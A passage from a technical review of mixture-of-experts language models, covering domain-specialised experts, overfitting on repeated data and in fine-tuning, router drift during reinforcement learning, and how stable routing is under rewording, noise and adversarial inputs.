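Both studies tested models on eight familiar domains and eight new ones, which included tweets, computer code and commercial contracts. The table gives perplexities (lower is better) for the largest size, at which a dense model has 1.3 billion parameters.

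| Model | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| *DEMix Layers*: dense, equal data from each domain | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| *DEMix Layers*: one expert at a time | 13.8 | 21.1 |
| *DEMix Layers*: weighted experts | 13.4 | 17.0 |
| *Branch-Train-Merge*: dense | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| *Branch-Train-Merge*: weighted domain experts | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| *Branch-Train-Merge*: the same, without a shared seed | 13.3 | 17.8 |
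| *Branch-Train-Merge*: experts for random shares of the data | 17.4 | 20.4 |

A specialist used alone is fragile, as the argument predicts. Its perplexity rose by 7.3 on new domains, compared with 3.5 for the dense model, even though Gururangan and colleagues used whichever expert performed best on each new domain. The medical expert transferred poorly to most of the other training domains, while the web and news experts, which had learned from more varied text, transferred much better.

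In *Branch-Train-Merge*, a weighted combination of domain experts did better than the dense model on new text and had a smaller robustness gap (3.3 against 4.2). Combining several models cannot explain this by itself, because a combination of models trained on random shares of the data did worse than the dense model. Without the shared seed, perplexity rose by 0.3 on familiar domains and by 1.5 on new ones, so what the experts had learned in common helped more on unfamiliar text.

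These comparisons favour the specialists in two ways. First, weighting the experts requires running all of them, at least initially, so the model uses more computation than the dense one at inference. Second, both studies set the starting weights using 100 sequences from the new domain. When Gururangan and colleagues instead estimated the weights only from the text as the model processed it, their largest expert model scored 17.1, level with the dense model. Their smallest still had a clear lead, scoring 21.9 against the dense model's 25.3.

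### FlexOlmo

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger models so that organisations could contribute experts without sharing their data. They started from a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text. They then trained a new expert for each of seven other domains, alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward layers (the public expert). The combined model has 37 billion parameters and activates four of its eight experts for each token.

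Shi and colleagues also tested dense models that continued training on one domain alone. The table shows some of their scores.

| Model | MMLU | Reading and recall (five tests) | Mathematics (two tests) | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 58.8 | 8.2 | 76.0 |
| Mathematics only | 50.6 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 42.6 |
| Code only | 29.5 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 45.1 |
| News only | 36.4 | 48.6 | 2.5 | 77.7 |
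| Creative writing only | 31.5 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 56.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 60.4 | 59.8 | 48.5 | 80.7 |

The models trained only on code or creative writing fell most of the way to random guessing on MMLU. Because these models are dense, narrow training caused the drop, not the MoE design. The combined model kept most of the mathematics specialist's advantage and outperformed the public model on every test in the table.

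FlexOlmo has two safeguards for text that suits none of its specialists. The public expert remains available, and the router applies a negative bias to every specialist, so a specialist must be a clearly better match to displace the public expert. FlexOlmo also trains each specialist alongside the public expert. In a smaller version with four experts, omitting this step reduced the average score from 46.7 to 38.8 and the mathematics score from 51.5 to 19.3. Removing the bias lowered the average score by only 0.9 points.

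Removing the news expert comes closest to testing an unseen domain, because Shi and colleagues had excluded news from the public data. The removal made news writing worse and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected. But the public model had scored only 1.7 points below the news specialist, so news was hardly a severe shift for it. The older perplexity experiments are a cleaner test, although they used much smaller models.

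Shi and colleagues also compared a three-expert version with OLMo-2 7B, a dense model trained further from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. The MoE model averaged 52.8 and the dense model 49.8, with the largest gain in mathematics. The MoE model used 2.5 times as much computation per token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

### Domains that the model finds for itself

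Fixed domains require labels for the training text, and those labels may not suit the text the model later processes. EMO, a 2026 successor from some of the same researchers, uses only document boundaries instead of labels. During training, the router averages each expert's share over all the tokens in a document and selects a pool of experts with the highest averages. It then sends every token in that document only to experts in the pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so the model learns to work with pools of any size.

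This scheme depends on balancing expert use over large batches. With small batches, the balancing penalty would push each document's tokens towards all the experts while the pool confined them to a few, and Wang, Bhagia and Min found that training became unstable. Balancing over many documents removes this conflict. EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its router grouped tokens by subjects such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the comparison model's router grouped them by grammar.

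EMO's experts also differ in function. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the quarter of the experts that the router favoured for a given subject, accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 10 for the comparison model. With an eighth of the experts, accuracy fell by about 3 points for EMO and 15 for the comparison model. When they chose the experts at random, accuracy quickly approached chance as the number of experts fell, so accuracy on a subject would be poor if its text could reach only the wrong experts.

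With all its experts available, EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU against 42.4 for the comparison model, and between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower on the other four benchmarks or groups of benchmarks. Strong specialisation by domain therefore did little harm to general performance. But none of these tests used a domain withheld from training, so they do not show how well EMO's router would choose experts for a subject it had never encountered.

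## Overfitting on repeated data and in narrow fine-tuning

The second premise of the fragility argument is that each expert learns from only a share of the training data, and so overfits that share. The usual sign of overfitting is that training keeps lowering a model's loss on the training text but raises its loss on new text. Local overfitting applies the same idea to one expert. If $\bar{L}(i)$ is the average loss on the tokens that the router sends to expert $E_i$, its gap is

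$$G_i = \bar{L}_{\text{new}}(i) - \bar{L}_{\text{train}}(i).$$

A large gap suggests that the expert has memorised its tokens, but the memorisation may have happened elsewhere, because the same tokens also pass through attention, the other selected experts and every other layer. Researchers have therefore mostly measured overfitting in whole models and then looked for signs of it in the experts.

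### How little text an expert may see

In the earlier example, 4 of 64 experts were active and each processed a sixteenth of a training run of 1.6 billion tokens. Suppose that those tokens consist of 50 million unique tokens seen 32 times. If the router sends each token to the same experts on every pass, an expert sees only

$$\frac{4}{64} \times 50 \text{ million} \approx 3.1 \text{ million}$$

unique tokens, 32 times each. A dense layer sees all 50 million. Each expert is also smaller than the dense layer, usually a quarter as wide in this arrangement, so it has a quarter as many unique tokens per parameter rather than a sixteenth.

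This calculation assumes stable routing. If the router chose experts at random on every pass, the chance that a token never reached a given expert would be $(15/16)^{32}$, or about 13%. Each expert would train on about 44 million unique tokens, on average 2.3 times each. Whether experts run short of data therefore depends on both the number of experts and how early routing stabilizes.

### Repeating text in pretraining

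Jha and colleagues trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters on repeated text. Models with the same number of active parameters used equal compute because they trained on the same total number of tokens, about 20 per active parameter. Only the number of unique tokens varied, with repetition rates from 1 to 1,024 in the main experiments. The MoE models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and up to 8.5 billion total parameters. The training text included web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles.

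Dense models did slightly worse at 8 repetitions and much worse above 64. MoE models did noticeably worse at 4 repetitions. They were still ahead of the dense models at 16 but behind at 32. The table gives losses, averaged over five runs, for models with 80 million active parameters. The MoE model has 64 experts, as in the example above.

| Text | Dense, all unique | Dense, 32 repetitions | MoE, all unique | MoE, 32 repetitions |
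|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 3.17 |
| New web pages | 4.92 | 5.29 | 4.61 | 6.05 |
| New scientific papers | 4.48 | 4.93 | 4.12 | 5.66 |
| New encyclopedia articles | 4.67 | 5.16 | 4.31 | 5.87 |
| New code | 4.65 | 6.68 | 4.23 | 7.46 |
| Average of 11 new collections | 4.81 | 5.48 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

Repeating training data lowered the MoE model's training loss by more than 1 but raised its average loss on new text by 1.86, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 84%. The dense model's average loss on new text rose by 0.67, which cuts that probability by about 49%. All these small models scored close to chance on benchmarks such as MMLU, so the evidence comes almost entirely from prediction loss.

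The result hardly depended on the kind of text. When Jha and colleagues trained models on web pages, code, scientific papers or encyclopedia articles alone, the MoE models fell behind between 16 and 32 repetitions in every case. Filtering web pages more strictly made little difference to how fast the MoE models deteriorated. One pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over what remained after a filter removed more than 97% of it, though a milder filter might do better than either.

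### Total parameters

The damage grew with total parameters, not active ones. Adding experts or making each one larger increased it, and it was similar in models with the same total size. A dense model with 194 million parameters was damaged more than an MoE model with 158 million total parameters and less than one with 244 million, although both MoE models had only 80 million active parameters.

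This complicates the second premise, because a dense model has no experts that could run short of data, yet it seems to overfit about as much as an MoE model of the same total size. The capacity to store a lot of text may therefore be enough to explain the damage, without any division into specialists. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) had already used MoE models to predict how dense models, which need more compute, would behave on repeated text. As Jha and colleagues summarise it, that study tested a single model with 16 experts and concluded that parameter count drove the damage, while the amount of compute hardly mattered.

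The number of repetitions seems to matter apart from its effect on the number of unique tokens per total parameter. Jha and colleagues also trained models on four times as much text at the same repetition rates. These models had four times as many unique tokens per parameter, but they deteriorated in nearly the same way.

### Mild repetition and mixed text

A few passes over the same text do little harm. Li and colleagues found that an MoE model trained for two to three passes over 114 billion unique tokens did almost as well as one trained once on 309 billion tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on several benchmarks when trained on repeated text, however, so small differences in loss may understate the harm.

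Developers also rarely repeat all their text at the same rate. Encyclopedia articles are scarcer than web pages, and GPT-3, for example, trained for 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one over its main web collection. Jha and colleagues imitated this by mixing unrepeated web pages with repeated code or scientific papers. As code was repeated more, the loss on new code rose in the same way regardless of code's share of the mixture, while the loss on new web pages rose only when code made up at least half of it.

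Scientific papers did better, because repetition raised the loss on new papers less when papers made up a smaller share of the mixture. Jha and colleagues suggest that web text protected the model because it resembles scientific prose more than it resembles code. This is a plausible guess based on only two pairs of domains. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes the problem more generally. A model must see scarce text, such as German, enough times to learn from it, but begins to overfit past a certain number of repetitions. An MoE or dense model can thus overfit one small part of its training data even when the rest is plentiful.

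### Routing that settles early

Jha and colleagues suspected that repetition is worse for MoE models because their routing settles early. To measure this settling, they saved copies of each model during training, ran the same 16,384 tokens of new web text through all of them, and checked how often a token's highest-scoring expert stayed the same from one copy to the next.

In the 64-expert model, agreement was at chance (about 2%) at the first checkpoint. It had risen to 60% by a tenth of the way through training, stayed above 90% throughout the second half and ended above 95%. Routing became slightly more stable as data was repeated up to 16 or 32 times, then less stable with further repetition.

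These figures clearly show that experts do not receive random tokens on each pass, but they don't quite show that an expert keeps the same tokens throughout. If 10% of tokens changed experts from each copy to the next, and the changes were independent, only 35% would stay with the same expert across ten intervals. The measurement also covers only one of the four active experts and uses new text instead of the repeated training text.

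Jha and colleagues also measured how repetition changed the harm from knocking out an expert. Going from 1 to 32 repetitions multiplied the median harm by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. Repetition therefore made the models depend more on individual experts, as one would expect if each expert had memorised material that the others lacked. The models with the most experts were also the ones that repetition damaged most. Repetition also evened out how often different pairs of experts ran together, so the experts did not separate into isolated groups.

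### What dropout repairs

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any particular combination of them. Jha and colleagues found that strong dropout greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition. With enough of it, MoE models outperformed dense models even at 64 repetitions. Three related methods worked about as well:

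- applying dropout only inside the experts;
- randomly removing the output of individual experts;
- randomly removing the output of a whole feed-forward layer.

Strong dropout was harmful when there was little repetition, and none of the methods made a model trained on repeated text perform as well as one trained on the same amount of unique text. Dropout also helped the dense models, so it is not specifically a remedy for specialisation.

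Limiting the size of training updates had no measurable effect, nor did adding noise to the router's input or increasing weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. But Jha and colleagues raised weight decay to only four times its usual strength. They cite a 2026 study of data-constrained training by Lovelace and colleagues in which a tenfold increase in weight decay reduced a measure of overfitting by about 70%.

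They describe dropout's effect on routing in conflicting ways. In the main text, they report that models with dropout had less settled routing at 64 repetitions, "even though they overfit far less", but then conclude that dropout does not affect how settled the routing is. In the caption to the corresponding graph, they write that dropout makes routing more stable. "Even though" makes sense only if routing was at least as settled with dropout, so "less" may be a slip.

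If dropout made routing less stable, it could have reduced overfitting by giving each expert more varied tokens. If it left routing unchanged or made it more stable, it must have reduced overfitting in some other way, and Jha and colleagues argue that it changed what the experts learned.

At every repetition rate, knocking out an expert also reduced performance less when the model was trained with dropout. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained with missing values should perform better when an expert is missing, whether or not it has overfitted.

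### Correlation and cause

Repetition and total parameters are well-supported causes of the damage, because Jha and colleagues varied each directly. The evidence about routing and specialisation is only correlational. Routing also settled early in models that saw every token once, so early settling cannot cause overfitting without repetition. Greater dependence on individual experts could be a result of overfitting rather than its cause.

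A direct test of whether experts overfit partly because each sees a narrow share of the data would send repeated tokens to different experts on each pass, while keeping the model's size and training text the same. If overfitting fell, the narrow shares would be part of the cause. The closest experiment added noise to the router's input. This made no clear difference, but the noise may have changed too few routes to matter.

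### Fine-tuning on small tasks

Fine-tuning on a small task repeats data even more heavily, since a model may go over a few hundred examples many times. *Switch Transformers* (2021), a Google paper on models that activate one expert per token, warned that MoE models' extra parameters could worsen overfitting in this setting. One of its MoE models had more than 7 billion parameters, while the dense model with the same computation per token had 223 million.

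The proposed remedy for overfitting was to use much stronger dropout inside the experts than elsewhere. This improved results on two of four fine-tuning benchmarks and left the other two unchanged. Despite the concern about overfitting, the MoE models beat dense models of equal computation on most tasks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the smaller MoE model scored 79.5 against the dense model's 75.1, and the larger one scored 84.7 against 82.7. The exceptions were two sets of school science questions, where the dense model did better at one size or the other. However, training on the SuperGLUE tasks together could hide overfitting on the smallest of them.

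*ST-MoE* (2022) compared an MoE model with a dense model on two of those tasks, CommitmentBank (250 training examples) and ReCoRD (about 138,000). The MoE model had 32 experts in every fourth feed-forward layer. The dense model used roughly the same amount of computation, and both were pretrained on the same 500 billion tokens. The MoE model learned the training examples faster on both tasks. On new examples, it did worse than the dense model on CommitmentBank but several points better on ReCoRD.

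The second premise predicts this for small datasets, although the two tasks differ in more than size. Another experiment in *ST-MoE* gives reason to doubt that the experts are the main cause of overfitting. Fine-tuning everything except the experts, which held about 80% of the parameters, worked about as well on SuperGLUE as fine-tuning the whole model. If memorisation inside the experts had been the main problem, leaving them unchanged should have improved the results. Fine-tuning only the experts gave much worse results, but the training loss was also much higher, so those models had learned too little. A separate test on CommitmentBank would have been more informative, since the MoE model did well on SuperGLUE as a whole.

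Fine-tuning settings also matter. MoE models did best with small batches and high learning rates, while dense models did best with nearly the opposite. *ST-MoE* reports that MoE models beat dense ones on SuperGLUE at every setting tested, but that settings chosen for a dense model could hide the MoE model's advantage. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the same advice about settings after noting that MoE models transferred worse than dense ones in several studies, including one by Artetxe and colleagues. Some of the early evidence against MoE models may therefore reflect poorly chosen settings.

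### Fine-tuning on many tasks

In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023), MoE models generally did worse than dense models with equal computation when fine-tuned on a single task. The result reversed after instruction tuning, which trained the models to follow written instructions on 1,836 tasks. Zhou, Du and colleagues averaged scores on four groups of benchmarks, two of which they had excluded from training. At about 0.3 billion operations per token, the best MoE model scored 40.4 and the dense model 33.9. At 3.6 billion, the scores were 49.4 and 48.0.

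Zhou, Du and colleagues emphasise that MoE models gained more from instruction tuning than dense models did. Part of the larger gain comes from a lower starting point, because most of the MoE models scored close to zero on BBH before tuning when they had to answer directly. The final scores are better evidence, but they do not isolate the effect of experts either, since the dense T5 models had different pretraining data.

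The advantage also persisted when the instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on a single new task. Prior instruction tuning helped MoE models more than dense ones, especially when the new task had few examples. Training on a wide range of tasks thus seems to prevent much of the overfitting that narrow fine-tuning causes.

Freezing the experts during instruction tuning lowered the average score by 1.5 points in one model and 0.5 in another. Freezing only the router raised it by 0.3 and 0.4, which Zhou, Du and colleagues do not consider significant. They attribute these results to underfitting, meaning that the models had learned too little from so large a collection of tasks.

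Multilingual tests were an exception. All the instruction-tuned MoE models did poorly on them, and the largest solved only 15.5% of a set of mathematics problems in several languages. Zhou, Du and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on English instructions made the models too narrow. They compared the models with PaLM, a dense Google model with different pretraining data, so the experts may not be the cause of the poor results.

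### Router drift in reinforcement learning

Later work on fine-tuning has paid more attention to the router. During reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives a reward for each and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. Developers often reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model and correct for the difference with the ratio

$$w_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{token}_t)}.$$

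If an update sends a token to different experts, this ratio can change abruptly and destabilise training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, cite earlier findings that about 10% of the selected experts change after an update. They found that freezing the router made the model less able to adapt and that reusing the old version's routes restricted exploration, so they instead gave less weight to tokens whose routing had changed a lot. This raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B on five mathematics tests to 77.1, compared with 76.4 for the two best existing methods, a difference small enough to be chance.

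Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters (42 billion active) and 384 experts per layer. Xiaomi compared two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in whether the router could change. With a trainable router, the load across experts became very uneven within 20 steps of roughly 3 billion tokens each. In the layer Xiaomi examined, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average rose from 0.5% to 22%. With a frozen router, the load stayed steady.

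Xiaomi then restored the original router in the model with the uneven load and changed no other parameters. The load returned almost to normal, and benchmark scores did not change. The router had therefore caused the imbalance, and the experts still worked with the original routes. This was a problem of load and efficiency, and the experiment gives no evidence that the experts had overfitted.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning, even though its router was frozen. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experience, but the two groups used very different models and training methods.

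### Anchoring the router in fine-tuning

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, looked for a middle way between freezing the router and leaving it free. They first recorded $\pi_i$, the average share that the original router gave each expert over a question or an answer. During fine-tuning, they added a bias to each expert's score:

$$s_i' = s_i + \beta\left(\log \pi_i - \overline{\log \pi}\right),$$

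where the bar denotes the average over experts and $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta = 1$, an expert that originally received twice the share of another starts with an advantage of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The router can still learn to overrule this preference, and the bias is absent when the model is tested.

Moonlight-16B-A3B, which activates 6 of 64 routed experts, was fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from either mathematics or programming. The table shows accuracy on tests in the same field and in other fields.

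| Training examples | Method | Same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| | With a load-balancing penalty | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| | With the bias | 45.8 | 19.5 |
| Programming | Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.3 | 35.8 |
| | With a load-balancing penalty | 30.7 | 35.6 |
| | With the bias | 41.4 | 38.7 |

A simple penalty that kept the router's weights close to their original values worked almost as well, so the exact method seems unimportant. In a stricter version, Lee, Kim and colleagues forced all the tokens in a question or answer to the same experts, and accuracy fell sharply. A frozen router still routes each token separately, so this result is not evidence against freezing the router. The stricter version also used one kind of routing in training and another in testing.

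The benefit over ordinary fine-tuning did not extend to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the methods were about equal in mathematics and ordinary fine-tuning was best in programming. For Moonlight, the benefit shrank with more training data. The bias raised the average over all tests from 20.3 to 28.3 with 20,000 mathematics examples, but only from 40.4 to 41.4 with about 94,000 examples from another source. This fits the idea that more data makes the router less likely to drift in harmful ways, although the two datasets may differ in other respects.

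None of this directly measures local overfitting. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly even on tests in the same field, which an unstable match between router and experts could explain without any memorisation.

Changes in routing can also be useful. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that retraining only the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 12.6 million parameters, raised the F1 score on 2,000 test examples of one task from 0.46 to 0.80. The experts could already do most of what the task required, but the original router was not using them well.

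### When the second premise holds

The second premise holds best when an MoE model is trained many times on a small amount of text and compared with a dense model that has the same number of active parameters. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, the disadvantage outweighed the MoE model's other benefits by the time the text had been repeated 32 times. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can have a similar effect. There is little evidence that an MoE model overfits more than a dense model with the same number of total parameters.

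When unique text is plentiful, each expert can still receive a very large amount of it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro trained on 30 trillion tokens before its later training stages. With 8 of 384 experts active and an even load, each expert would have processed about 625 billion tokens. Each has at most about 38 million parameters, which gives more than 16,000 tokens per parameter. Jha and colleagues' smallest 64-expert model, at 32 repetitions, had about 9 unique tokens per expert parameter. Even if some of MiMo's text was repeated several times, its experts were not short of data.

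It is harder to say how many times such a large model can repeat data from a scarce domain before it overfits. Jha and colleagues' largest model had 8.5 billion total parameters, and performance began to decline at lower repetition rates in larger and sparser models. If that trend continues, a model with a trillion parameters could overfit the data for a rare language or a small technical field after fewer than four passes, while still learning normally from the rest of its data.

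## How a change in wording or data alters routing

The third premise of the fragility argument is that reworded or unfamiliar input is sent to experts that handle it poorly. Rewording has this effect only if the router selects different experts and they process the tokens less well than the original ones. Unfamiliar data may have no earlier route to compare with, so in that case the premise depends on whether the layer contains better experts than the ones the router picks.

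### How far the scores can move

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put a limit on how much a router's scores can differ between two tokens, which they call Proposition 1. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the router vectors $w_i$, so that $Wx$ lists a token's scores. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the few directions that account for most of the tokens' vectors. For any two tokens $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert.$$

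On the right-hand side, $\lVert W\Pi \rVert$ measures how strongly the router responds to the main directions, and $\lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert$ measures how far apart the tokens are along them. The last term covers all other directions and is usually small. If the router's response is 0.5, the tokens are 0.4 apart along the main directions, and the last term is negligible, then each expert's score can differ by at most 0.2 between the two tokens.

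The bound isn't useful for tokens whose vectors are far apart. Using 16 passages of web text, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed that only tokens with similar vectors had reliably similar scores in the middle layers of five models.

Among 100 whole passages of web text and 100 of mathematical text, those with more similar average vectors also used more similar experts. Passages from different collections had less similar vectors than passages from the same one, which explains why a change of domain tends to change the routing.

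A paraphrase should therefore take the same route as the original if the model represents both in nearly the same way. The bound does not guarantee similar representations, and one changed word can shift the vectors of all later tokens through attention.

### Why the selection can still jump

Scores change gradually with the input, but the set of selected experts changes abruptly. Suppose the two leading experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and a small change in the input raises the second score by 0.2. If the model activates one expert per token, it now runs a different one. If it activates two and rescales their weights to add up to one, the same two experts still run, and their weights only change from 0.525 and 0.475 to 0.475 and 0.525.

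When the router activates two experts, the selection changes if the third-highest score passes the second. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.95, a rise of 0.1 in the third score replaces the second expert. But the replaced expert had a weight of only 0.27, so most of the layer's output stays the same.

At the point where one expert replaces another, both have the same score and therefore the same weight $g$. The layer's output jumps by

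$$g\,\bigl(E_{\text{new}}(x) - E_{\text{old}}(x)\bigr).$$

The harm from routing a token to a different expert depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ for that token, not on how much they differ on other text. The layer also adds its output to its input vector, which the switch does not change.

Models often switch experts even when the text is unaltered. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialisation, scored runs of ten tokens by how consistently they used the same experts, and leading models scored between 0.12% and 1.67%. Consistency was 21% to 56% higher for names and technical terms. The paper calls the switching "expert jitter" and suggests, without testing this, that the path around the experts smooths it out. The models clearly work despite the switching.

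### Noisy and scrambled input

Researchers have mostly tested the stability of routing with random noise. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a typical method, which adds noise to each token's vector before an MoE layer and measures the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts selected with and without the noise. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1% to 5% of the vectors' average length.

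These disturbances are larger than they sound, because the noise affects every coordinate. In a vector of 1,024 numbers, if the noise in each coordinate is 1% of the vector's length, the total noise is about $\sqrt{1024} \times 1\% = 32\%$ of that length. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, report that small random noise changes which experts ordinary routers select, and they call such routing brittle. How brittle routing is on real text depends on whether rewording moves the vectors as far as the noise does.

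Changes in routing affect the model's output. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that disturbed the routing directly while keeping the prompt and parameters fixed. As the disturbance grew, the token that was originally most likely fell in rank, and fewer of the original 20 most likely tokens stayed in the top 20. The goal was to make the model's answers more varied, and these measurements don't show whether its predictions got worse.

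Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested unfamiliar input by shuffling or reversing the tokens in 16 passages of web text. They measured the router's confidence, which is the largest softmax share it gives any expert, averaged over the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \, p_i(x_t).$$

Router confidence was lower on the scrambled text than on the original. The proposed explanation is that training aligns the router with the directions in which ordinary text varies, and that the vectors of scrambled text lie less along those directions, so the experts' scores are closer together.

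Lower confidence does not by itself change which experts are selected. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the leading expert a share of 64%. Halving every score lowers that share to 46% but keeps the experts in the same order. It also halves the gaps between scores, so a smaller disturbance can change the order. Routing may therefore be less stable, as well as less confident, on unfamiliar text.

Shuffled text is an extreme case that no ordinary writer would produce. The experiment also does not show that the router chose poor experts for it.

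### Paraphrases

No published study appears to measure how much the experts selected for a text overlap with those selected for a paraphrase of it. The most relevant comparison is in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), which looked for experts tied to particular facts in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method needs versions of the same question, some that the model answers correctly and some that it doesn't. Ten English paraphrases of each question worked less well than versions in 31 languages, partly because the model tended to get all the paraphrases right or all of them wrong. Expert use also varied less across paraphrases than across translations, though the paper gives no figure for the overlap.

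Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, measured something close to the effect of rewording. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others, as with a river bank and a savings bank. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models to define the word in each sentence, and counted the experts that the two cases had in common. To compare models with different numbers of experts, they used the score

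$$\frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}{\text{maximum overlap} - \text{expected overlap}}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 activates 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. If two selections shared four experts, their overlap score, corrected for chance, would be (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.48.

In all three models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The difference was larger in middle layers, and DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest difference of the three models. Routing therefore follows meaning to some extent, which should help keep it stable when only the wording changes. But the two sentences in each pair shared the key word, which a paraphrase often replaces, and the token itself also affects routing, especially in early layers.

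Both results suggest that an ordinary paraphrase leaves much of the routing unchanged, at least while the model processes the prompt. Routing may still diverge during generation, as it did for some pairs of prompts in Ling-mini.

Researchers could easily run a direct test of whether rewording a question causes misrouting. They could ask the same questions in several phrasings and record which experts process the words the phrasings share. They could then make the model route those words in the reworded version as it did in the original. If its answers improved, the rewording had caused misrouting.

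### When experts make a model smoother

Some theory predicts that dividing work among experts makes a model less sensitive to changes in its input. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, studied this through the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a model's output to the change in input that causes it. The smaller the constant, the less the output can change for a given change in input.

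A model that runs only the highest-scoring experts has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant in general. Puigcerver and colleagues therefore analysed a model that runs all its experts and weights them by their softmax shares. Its sensitivity comes partly from the experts themselves and partly from the router. With two experts whose shares are $p$ and $1-p$, the router's part is

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert E_1(x) - E_2(x) \rVert \, \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert.$$

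The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the router gives two experts equal weight and about 0.01 when one expert has 99% of the weight. As with the jump in a sparse model, the risk of a large change in output is greatest when the two experts have similar weights but produce very different outputs.

The experts' own sensitivity can be lower than a dense model's. Suppose each expert is a linear function, a fixed rule assigns each input to an expert, and different experts receive data in directions at right angles to each other. A dense linear model must fit all the data, so its coefficient vector is the sum of the experts' vectors. If there are $E$ experts with vectors of equal length, the dense model's vector is $\sqrt{E}$ times as long as each expert's, and its Lipschitz constant is larger by the same factor. With 64 experts, the dense model would be eight times as sensitive as the MoE model.

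The result depends on how the data is divided. If one expert's inputs are the negatives of another's but have the same targets, the best dense linear model always outputs zero, so it has no sensitivity. Each expert fits only its own half of the data and is more sensitive.

Language models don't meet these conditions. Their routers are learned, so tokens can move from one expert to another, which a fixed assignment rules out. Their experts are not linear. In some models, the tokens' vectors also share a large component, as the discussion of load balancing described, so different experts' inputs are not at right angles. The result shows that a suitable division of the data can make a model smoother, but it doesn't show that language models learn such a division.

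Puigcerver and colleagues also tested image classifiers with 32 experts per MoE layer, two of them active for each image patch. They attacked the classifiers by slightly altering the images' pixels in whatever way most increased the model's errors. The share of routes that changed in the first MoE layer reached about 20% with a standard attack and 50% with a stronger one. The MoE model still kept its advantage over a smaller dense model.

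Their explanation is that experts competing for the same token usually produce similar outputs for it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not swap the experts while leaving the image unchanged. When they fine-tuned the model on altered images, its routing generally changed less under attack as well.

### Sparse activation as a noise filter

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) gives another reason why experts could help. It compares an MoE model with a dense model that has the same total number of parameters. In the paper's theory, an input's features fall into separate blocks, one for each expert. Only one block carries information about any given input, but random noise affects all of them. A dense model reads every block and picks up noise from the irrelevant ones, while an MoE model reads only the selected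 expert's block.

To see the size of the effect, suppose there are four equally common blocks with one feature each, and the correct answer equals the relevant feature, which has a variance of 4. The noise has a variance of 1. The best dense model multiplies each feature by 0.5, because larger coefficients would add too much noise. The best expert multiplies its own feature by 0.8. The table gives the mean squared error, which would be 4 for a model that always answered zero.

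| Situation | Dense | MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Twice the noise variance, correct expert | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| False signal of twice the normal strength in another block, wrong expert | 6.0 | 14.9 |

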